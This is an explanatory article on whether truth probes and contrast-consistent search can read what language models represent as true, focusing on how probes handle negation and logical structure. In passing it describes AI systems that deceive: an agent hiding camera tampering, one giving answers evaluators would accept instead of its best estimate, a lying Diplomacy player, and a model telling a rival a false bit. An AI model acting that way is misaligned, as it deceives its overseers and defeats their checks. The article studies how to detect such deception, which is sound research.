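# Can latent-knowledge elicitation rely on language models representing logical structure systematically?

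## What truth probes read and what they assume about logic

Latent knowledge is information a model holds internally, whether or not its answers express it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report that information, even when the people asking cannot check the answer, and it is an open problem in AI safety research. One line of work on large language models tries to read the information from the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence. Researchers usually try to find out whether the model treats a sentence, such as "Paris is in France", as true.

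These methods depend on assumptions about logic. A truth detector that works on "Paris is in France" is of little use if it fails on "Paris is not in France", and one family of methods relies almost entirely on the relation between a statement and its negation. Researchers disagree about whether language models handle "not", "and", "or" and words like "all" consistently enough for these methods to work. Some think capable models do, and some think the assumption fails. Others think models represent truth but mix it with polarity, which is whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

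### Why answers are not enough

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. People use it to pick plans whose predicted footage looks good, but some plans tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever happens off screen. The model may well contain information about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, saw the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

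Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a plainer example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A system receives weather reports with temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can score answers about temperature, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on whether the sun was shining. The system might learn to give its best estimate of the sunshine, or it might learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as correct. Either way, it would give the same answers to the questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely dishonesty is, and it does not rule out strategies that look at more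 than behaviour.

A model's answers can also be unreliable for more ordinary reasons. A model that imitates human text may pick up common misconceptions, and one that learns from human ratings may make errors the raters cannot detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) attribute both problems to a mismatch between the training objective and the truth, which larger models alone would probably not remove.

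You can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot collect the dollar, but researchers can inspect every internal state of a model, change it and run the model again. They think sceptics who say there is nothing to find, because a language model only predicts the next word, confuse what a system was trained for with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth in some domains, so whether a given model does too is an empirical question.

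### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a vector of numbers. A stack of layers, usually several dozen, then updates these vectors in turn. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

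Most researchers read activations at the last token, because information only flows forward and so only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives causal evidence for this choice. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. Swaps at the statement's last word and full stop were among the few that moved the model's output towards "TRUE". They then read activations at the full stop, because those at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all the statements about China in one cluster.

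A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for some property, here truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard linear form:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training set, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vector w so that true statements score high and false ones score low. The trained w is a truth direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the statement scores. Marks and Tegmark also use a cruder method, in which w is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

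Accuracy is the share of statements a probe scores on the correct side of a cut-off, so it depends on where the cut-off is set. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC near 0 means that almost every true statement scores below almost every false one, so the probe separates the two groups cleanly but with the labels swapped. Reversing the sign of its scores would turn an AUROC of 0.01 into 0.99. Poulis and colleagues call this inverted separation, and they found it in early layers of a Llama model when they applied probes trained on affirmative statements to negated ones.

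Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about animals. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the model's real weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights. So the structure the probes found comes from the model's training rather than from noise. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports both general truth directions, which work across many kinds of claim, and narrow ones. With four general directions projected out, probes still did well on the domain they were trained on but fell towards chance elsewhere.

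### Four sentences about Paris

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and features other than truth may also separate them. Four example sentences are enough to show this problem.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Italy. | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Italy. | yes | no |

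Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on affirmative sentences, like those in the top two rows, where the two columns of answers are identical. The probe is fitted only to activations and labels, so training a "truth" probe and training a "belongs together" probe are the same calculation with the same result. Adding more affirmative sentences about cities would not help. Marks and Tegmark call the rival feature "close association". Another rival is the probability of the text. In LLaMA-2-70B, it correlates with truth at 0.85 for affirmative city statements and at −0.63 for negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the most likely country is still France.

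*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines the same labelling problem in a different task, where a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials fits both labels equally well. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs against them must sum to one. A probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 as a truth detector on rival trials because it ranked them in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained the information about the true bit.

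Suppose the probe in the Paris example does detect association. Its AUROC is 1 on the affirmative sentences but 0 on the negated ones, because it scores the false sentence "Paris is not in France" above the true one. Pooling all four sentences gives four pairs of one true and one false sentence. The probe orders one pair correctly and one wrongly, and ties on the other two, so its pooled AUROC is 0.5. The same probe can look perfect, inverted or useless depending on the test set, so a result that pools the two polarities can be badly misleading.

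The obvious repair is to add negated sentences to the training set, but this requires the model to represent more. Suppose its activations carry only two features: A, which is 1 if the city and country belong together, and N, which is 1 if the sentence contains "not". A linear probe can then only compute aA + bN + c. A sentence is true when exactly one feature is 1, so true sentences score a + c or b + c. False sentences have neither or both, so they score c or a + b + c. Each pair of scores adds up to a + b + 2c, so no cut-off can have both true scores above it and both false scores below. Truth is the exclusive-or of A and N here, and a linear probe can't compute that from A and N alone. If a linear probe does succeed on the mixed set, the model must already have done some of the work of combining the two features.

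Training and testing on negated sentences alone shows much less. Association with its sign reversed gives a perfect score there too.

### What "systematic" means

The term "systematic" comes from cognitive science. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) called linguistic abilities systematic because the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. An English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who has only memorised parts of a phrase book may be able to say one but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue that minds need representations built from reusable parts, which they thought the neural networks of the day lacked.

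Inferential coherence, a related property in the same debate, is closer to what probes need. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that a system with this property can make every inference of a given kind if it can make one. If such a system can infer that Rome is in Italy from "Rome is in Italy and cats are mammals", it can infer the first half of any sentence that joins two claims with "and".

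A language model handles a logical operator systematically if the operator has the same effect on truth value whatever the content. For example, "not" should reverse the truth value of the claim it negates, whether that claim is about cities, animals or Spanish vocabulary. A model that relied on memorized phrases might get "Paris is not in Italy" right but "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" wrong. A probe needs this regularity to appear in the activations, however the network produces it, so none of this requires accepting Fodor and Pylyshyn's position on architecture.

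### Four requirements that often run together

"The model represents truth systematically" can mean at least four things. These meanings overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for calling a representation belief-like, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Their uniformity condition is about subject matter, however, while the dispute over logic is mostly about sentence form.

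The weakest requirement is that, for each form of compound sentence, a probe trained on labelled examples of that form can separate true sentences from false ones. The probe can be different for each form.

A stronger requirement is that the same direction w works for every form, including "Paris is in France", its negation, and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy". This can fail even when truth can be decoded perfectly within each form. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the type "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separate into true and false along opposite directions. In the 70B model, both types separate along the same direction.

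Coherence requires that the probabilities a probe gives to a statement and its negation sum to one, and that "A and B" never gets a higher probability than A. A probe can have a good AUROC without being coherent, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to every true sentence and 0.7 to every false one has an AUROC of 1, but its scores for "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy" sum to 1.6. Coherence also doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks truth, since, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a feature such as "most Westerners believe this" may be just as coherent.

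Finally, the model may not use the representation when it answers. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) distinguishes carrying information from playing a role in behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to find their way. The test for a language model is to alter the representation and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

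In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) reports that probes perfectly separated true from false negated city statements in two base models (models after pretraining only, before any training as an assistant). But one model's answers barely reflected the distinction, and the other's ordered the statements the wrong way round. A probe trained on affirmative statements separated the negated ones with the wrong sign in both models, so its direction apparently tracked whether city and country belong together, regardless of "not". Laubrock takes the perfect scores to show that the models had combined the fact with the negation. That inference would be weaker if the probes were given only negated statements, because a probe could then score equally well by reading the association between city and country in reverse.

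### What each kind of method needs

A supervised probe learns to separate true from false statements using labeled examples. Truth must be decodable from the model's activations for the sentence forms in the training data, and it must be decodable along a single direction if one linear probe is to cover several forms. That direction must also work for any new forms the probe is applied to. Elicitation nearly always requires this kind of generalization, because people can only label claims they can check. Training the probe doesn't require coherence, but coherence is an easy test to run afterwards. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a good probe should still give "even" and "odd" probabilities that sum to one. A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, but showing that a model answered against what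 it takes to be true requires more than decoding the truth from its activations.

Consistency methods use no labels, so they assume more about the model. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues. It takes contrast pairs, two texts that differ only in asserting opposite answers to one question, and looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two scores are confident and sum to one. Burns and colleagues state that the activations must already contain the answer, in the sense that a small supervised probe could find it. The same direction must also work for both texts in a pair, and the scores along it must be coherent under negation. The model again does not have to use this direction, and part of the method's appeal is that it might work where the model's answers are unreliable.

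Another assumption is that few features other than truth satisfy the consistency condition. Association, at least, does not, because it gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same high score, and two high scores cannot sum to one. The condition therefore rules out confusing association with truth, which training on affirmative sentences allows, provided the activations contain a feature that satisfies the condition better.

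## The case for relying on logical consistency

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. Exactly one of "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" is true, though the two texts have nearly the same topic, tone and length. Burns and colleagues argue that few features other than truth reverse between paired answers in this way, so searching for one that does could find truth without labels showing which answers are right.

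Models plausibly have such a feature, because information about truth helps with many of their training tasks. The consistency condition also applies equally well to claims nobody can check. Burns and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying. Its activations might encode which of its statements are false, even if the statements themselves are useless as evidence.

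### How contrast-consistent search works

The input to CCS is a set of yes-no questions without answers. Researchers turn each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". They run the model on both, leaving its weights unchanged, and record the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

The two texts differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent and confident, and useless. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately:

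φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ is the average for all the "No" texts. Subtracting each average from the activations in its group removes whatever the texts in that group have in common.

This step works best when "yes" is the right answer about half the time. Suppose a truth feature has the value 1 on true texts and −1 on false ones, and "yes" is right for a share q of the questions. The feature then averages 2q − 1 over the "Yes" texts. If q is a half, the average is zero and normalisation leaves the feature unchanged. If q is 1, every "Yes" text has the average value, so normalisation removes the feature. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance can make the method fail. In *Three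 Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS probes on solutions to school maths problems. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than those trained on a balanced set, as expected, but probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well or better, which the arithmetic does not fully explain.

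The probe has the linear form from the previous section, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b). Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores sum to one. A probe that always gives 0.5 meets that condition but is uninformative, so the confidence loss pushes the lower score in each pair towards zero. Scoring everything 0 would minimize the confidence loss on its own, so the method needs both losses. The table gives the losses on one question whose right answer is "yes".

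| Probe | Score for "Yes" text | Score for "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Good, but with true and false swapped | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Incoherent, accepts both answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |
| Incoherent, rejects both answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |

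A constant score of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.2, slightly better than a constant score of 0.5. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) uses 0.2 as the loss an informative probe should beat.

Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. This suits "Are cats mammals?" but not questions that are vague or that the model cannot answer, for which a middling score would be right. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing maths solutions with political value judgements. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8. But for every method without labels for the task itself, including CCS, scores varied almost as much on the political judgements as on the maths solutions.

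After training, CCS averages its two estimates that the answer is "yes":

p̃ = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

A contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe predicts "yes" if p̃, the average of the "Yes" text's score and one minus the "No" text's score, is above 0.5. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) shows that this is equivalent to checking whether θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive, so the prediction depends only on the difference between the two activations. A probe can therefore predict correctly even when its scores are inconsistent. If it scores the "Yes" text 0.95 and the "No" text 0.90, it rates both answers as likely true, but p̃ is 0.525 and the prediction is still "yes". Roger found that probes often scored both answers high or both low on test data, and that their loss was sometimes worse than 0.2, yet they remained accurate. High accuracy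 from CCS is thus weak evidence that the scores satisfy the logical constraints that motivated the method.

### Which cluster is "true"

The first two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS can sort answers into two clusters without determining which cluster contains the true answers. No fact about negation can determine this, because a statement and its negation still have opposite values if you swap "true" and "false" everywhere.

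"And" can show which CCS cluster holds the true statements, because swapping true and false turns "and" into "or". Burns and colleagues describe joining two statements that CCS puts in different clusters, such as "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237". The two have opposite truth values, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, whichever of them is true. The cluster containing the joined statement must therefore be the false one. Joining them with "or" gives a true statement, which identifies the true cluster.

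The procedure needs no labels, but it works only if the direction that separates simple true and false statements also puts "A and B" on the false side whenever either half is false. If the probe responded only to the last clause, conjunctions would land in either cluster depending on the order of their halves, and the tie between the clusters would remain. If it scored all sentences with "and" highly for some unrelated reason, the procedure would pick the wrong cluster with high confidence. A version of CCS that used no labels at all would therefore rely on the model representing "and" or "or" systematically, as well as negation.

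Burns and colleagues offered this as possible in principle. In their experiments, they tried both ways of naming the clusters on each test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses one bit of information from the test labels and prevents accuracy from falling below 50%. Roger measured how much a probe can gain from this by scoring untrained random directions. These directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, though trained CCS probes did better. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues still used labels to choose the sign.

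### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all from 2021 or earlier and small by today's standards. Only GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was of the type that now dominates, which processes text from left to right and predicts the next token. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have a separate encoder that processes the whole input first. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained to fill in hidden words.

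The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, news topics, story endings, yes-no questions, common sense and whether one text implies another. Most contributed 1,000 examples, 60% for unlabelled training and 40% for testing, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. The baseline was each model's own answer, the label it gave the higher probability after an adjustment that made it choose both labels equally often. RoBERTa and DeBERTa needed extra training before they could answer. A probe trained with labels served as the upper bound.

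| Model | Own answers (%) | CCS (%) | Probe with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, which closes about a quarter of the gap between those answers and the probe trained with labels. More than half of that gain comes from T5. The averages leave out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as that of the models' own answers from one prompt wording to another.

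For GPT-J, CCS beat the model's answers but reached only 61.7%, on a measure that cannot go below 50%. The labelled probe reached 78.1% on the same activations, so a linear probe could find much more than CCS did. Roger's experiments suggest part of the reason. When text such as "That's right!" followed the answer, CCS did much worse on GPT-J's last layer, while a labelled probe was unaffected. The drop was smaller eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mostly keeps information that helps predict the next token, and that the truth of the earlier statement may not help much after such an ending.

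Other results from 2022 support the method more strongly than the averages do. When Burns and colleagues prefixed the prompt with a series of absurd questions and answers, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen simply because the prompt was unusual, and not because the model was imitating falsehoods while its activations still contained the truth. None of the experiments involved a model that lied deliberately.

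In another test, they used a version of DeBERTa without the extra training and placed the candidate answer in the middle of the text, so that the model's output at the end of the text should have contained little information about it. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

CCS probes also worked across tasks. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. Roger found that a single probe trained on all the datasets a model could solve did about as well as separate ones. CCS had therefore found something the tasks share. But it had not found a unique truth direction, because Roger also found at least 20 directions at right angles to one another that did nearly as well.

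Burns and colleagues say that CCS can only work if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it. They could not say exactly when that happens.

### How much the consistency condition contributes

If CCS works because of the logic of truth, methods that leave that logic out should do worse. Burns and colleagues tried one that takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. It averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Fry and colleagues compared several objectives on five datasets, using activations from three models. CCS averaged 71.1%, the principal component 73.1%, random directions 63.9% and labelled probes 86.7%. Their own best objective reached 75.6%, but they used labels to tune it. They concluded that the success comes from the contrast pairs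 and that the exact loss matters little.

This does not make the logic irrelevant, because the pairs already build it in. Let A be the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and B that of the "No" text. Then:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The left side, which the principal component maximises, is large when the scores are spread out and when A tends to be high where B is low. These conditions closely resemble confidence and consistency. So the comparison shows that a particular formula isn't needed, but not whether the search could work without opposite answers.

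Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two CCS loss terms separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets where CCS has 87% to 100% accuracy. The confidence loss alone gave 81% to 100%. The consistency loss, which encodes the logical condition, gave only 60% to 70% on its own.

Consistency is easy to satisfy along a direction where activations hardly vary, because every text scores about 0.5 and the two scores in a pair sum to one. The confidence loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS) makes the search favor directions with a lot of variation instead. That helps when truth is a prominent feature of the activations, but misleads when something else is more prominent. Schouten and Bloem propose that the sum of the two activations in a pair should vary little along the chosen direction compared with the activations themselves. This version has an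 exact solution, so the result no longer depends on where training starts. It matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS was reliable.

It also ranks the other candidate directions, which helped to explain why CCS usually scored near chance with Llama-2-7B on COPA, one of the original ten datasets. The task in COPA is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The top-ranked direction tracked whether the event in the answer was pleasant or unpleasant, because the two options often differ in that way as well as in truth. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time. More generally, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS condition.

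### Opposite answers without the word "not"

Burns and colleagues describe CCS in terms of a statement and its negation, but most of their contrast pairs differ in the answer given. For reviews the two answers are "positive" and "negative", for news topics they are often "choice 1" and "choice 2", and for questions they are "yes" and "no". In one common-sense dataset they are two complete solutions to a practical problem. The method only requires that the two answers cannot both be correct.

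This still requires the model to relate the answer to the question. If its activations only had separate features for whether cats are mammals and whether the text ends in "Yes", the first would be the same in both texts and normalisation would remove the second, leaving no difference for CCS to detect.

The pairs do not assume that "not" inside a sentence reverses its truth value, and they do not test it. A model could ignore "not" altogether, and a probe on it could score "Cats are not mammals. Yes" at 0.95 and "Cats are not mammals. No" at 0.05. Both scores are badly wrong, but they sum to one, and the loss is as low as that of the good probe in the table. Only a comparison across pairs exposes the error. "Cats are not mammals. No" makes the same claim as "Cats are mammals. Yes" and should get the same score.

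Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, make this kind of comparison using harmful and harmless claims about social groups instead of plain facts. In some pairs, the two claims differ only by "not", and each claim appears with both "Yes" and "No". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Models that had separated the original claims coherently then did worse, which suggests that "not" had mattered as more than an extra token.

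CCS can also form its pairs from a sentence and its negation, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". This use does assume that the model handles "not" systematically, and CCS failed on such pairs in later tests.

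## The case against: probes that fail on the word "not"

The best-known tests of truth probes on negated sentences come from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. They tested two methods, one that uses labels and one that doesn't, on short factual sentences and their negations, and both methods failed. They argue that better training would probably not be enough, because features other than truth can meet each method's criteria.

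### Probes that worked on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced the method with labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a language model needs some internal signal of whether a sentence is true, because its truth affects what text is likely to come next. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well explain that this is an old misconception.

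To look for the signal, they compiled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built the sentences on the first five topics from tables of data. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with the number from another row makes it false. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then removed 48 sentences whose labels a human annotator had questioned.

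Their probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it can respond to combinations of features that a single direction would miss. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that what it had learned carried over to a new topic. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 83% for Llama-2-7B and 71% for OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. OPT's accuracy was only about 54% when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly.

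The probes had therefore found something that different topics share, but almost all the sentences were affirmative. Azaria and Mitchell also listed the probe's scores for a few extra sentences, two of them negated. "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" scored 0.08. Both are false, so a probe that gave a low score to any negated sentence would also have gotten them right.

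### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. They also added a seventh dataset of 10,000 sentences about capitals. For each topic and layer they kept the most accurate of ten probes, whereas Azaria and Mitchell averaged three, so the comparison if anything favours the probes. On affirmative sentences about new topics, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%.

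They then negated some of the sentences about facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. One set of probes had been trained only on affirmative sentences about other topics.

Another set of probes had much more help in training. Before the test on negated facts, these probes trained on all seven affirmative datasets, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. For the test on negated sentences about companies, the probes trained on the same affirmative datasets and on negated facts.

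| Test sentences | Training data | Layer 52 (%) | Layer 56 (%) | Layer 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | affirmative, other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | affirmative, other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | all affirmative, plus negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | affirmative, other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | affirmative, other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
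| Negated companies | all affirmative, plus negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

After training on affirmative sentences, five of the six results on negated sentences were below 50%. The extra training raised all six above 50%, but none reached 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences, but not in even slightly different ones, rather than a representation of truth itself.

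The results with extra training are weaker evidence than they may seem. The seven affirmative datasets contain about 16,000 sentences, so the 550 negated ones made up only about 3% of the training data. A probe could misclassify all of them and lose only three points of training accuracy, so training did little to make it learn what "not" does, even if the activations contained the information.

### What accuracy below 50% shows

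An accuracy of 37% on negated sentences is very unlikely to come from guessing, even if there were only 200 test sentences. The probe must have responded to something related to the truth of these sentences and read it the wrong way round. Swapping its answers would give an accuracy of 63%. An accuracy of 50% would be harder to interpret, because the activations might contain nothing about whether the sentences are true, or the probe might call them all false.

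The probe scored higher on negated statements than it would have if it ignored "not", which is the simplest explanation for its errors. A probe that ignored "not" would give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same score as "The earth orbits the sun", so it would get the negated sentence right only when it got the affirmative one wrong. With an accuracy of about 82% on facts, it would get about 18% of negated facts right, but the actual probe got 37% to 41%. For companies, it would get 23% to 28%, but the actual probe got 43% to 56%.

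So "not" did change the scores, but not in the way it would if they tracked truth. Accuracy alone cannot show how they changed. "Not" may have reversed the scores of some sentences and left others unchanged, or it may have moved all the scores in one direction, so that most fell on the same side of the cut-off. The second would pull accuracy towards 50% even if nearly every true sentence scored below nearly every false one. AUROC would help distinguish these cases, but Levinstein and Herrmann's tables give only accuracy. A later explanation is that models have two directions related to truth, one of which reverses under negation, and that training a probe on affirmative sentences mixes them.

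### Contrast pairs made with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B with CCS, a method that doesn't use labels, on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The probes reached a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy, where 50% is the minimum for CCS. The table gives results for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
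|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The probes' losses were excellent, far below the 0.2 that a constant score can reach. About half the affirmative sentences are true, so a confident and accurate probe would give them an average score of about 0.5. At layers 56 and 60, the average was instead close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones, because the probes had learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation. At layer 52, they had found some other feature that satisfied the loss but had nothing to do with truth.

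Normalisation is supposed to prevent this. Following Burns and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann subtracted each group's average activation and divided by the group's standard deviation. For a linear probe, this rules out a perfect split between affirmative and negated training sentences, because such a split would put the two groups' averages on opposite sides of the probe's cut-off, and normalisation makes both averages zero. A probe with a hidden layer can still use other differences, such as how each group's activations are spread around their average.

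The 2023 paper did not make this distinction. The version of *Still no lie detector for language models* published in *Philosophical Studies* has a note crediting Daniel Filan with pointing out that the linear probes could not separate the two groups after normalisation. The linear probes still failed, finding directions that had a low loss but were uncorrelated with truth.

These results are a serious problem for CCS, but they are weaker evidence about the model. A search that stops at the first feature with a low loss may miss truth even when the activations contain it. When the statements in a pair differ by "not", a probe can also get a low loss by detecting that word instead of truth, and the normalisation prevents this only for linear probes.

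### Other properties the probes could have found

Negation was meant as an example of a wider problem. People can only label sentences whose truth is clear to them, so a labelled dataset leaves out claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Any property that goes along with truth in the sentences that remain would give a probe equally good results. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven candidates:

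- true and contains no negation
- true and written in the style of Wikipedia
- true and easy to verify online
- true and verifiable
- true and socially acceptable to assert
- true and commonly believed
- true or asserted in textbooks
- true or believed by most Westerners
- true or ambiguous
- accepted by the scientific community
- believed by a particular person

Some of these properties are easy to test. A researcher can label "Paris is not in Italy" as easily as "Paris is in France", so adding negated sentences can rule out the first property. Testing "true and verifiable" would require true sentences that nobody can verify, and nobody could label those with confidence, even though they are the sentences for which people most want a truth probe. Herrmann and Levinstein say in their later paper on standards for belief that adding negations to a dataset is easy enough, but that removing the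 other properties will be harder.

Wrong labels make the problem worse, because the probe learns to predict the label. If the people who label the data share a misconception, a probe that tracks what is commonly believed will score better than one that tracks truth.

The list shows what the data fail to rule out, not what the probes found. A model may have no simple feature for "true and verifiable", in which case a probe could not learn it. How likely each mistake is depends on which features are prominent in the model, and experiments have to settle that. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an example that doesn't depend on negation. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on five more ordinary kinds of true and false statement. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so more varied training data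 can help a lot with statements that people can label.

Even an accurate probe may not show what the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. Someone could make good forecasts by reversing his predictions, but those forecasts would not be the uncle's opinions. Similarly, a probe can turn information in the activations into correct answers that the model itself never reaches.

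Levinstein and Herrmann argue that CCS cannot single out truth by logical coherence, because many of the listed properties are coherent too.

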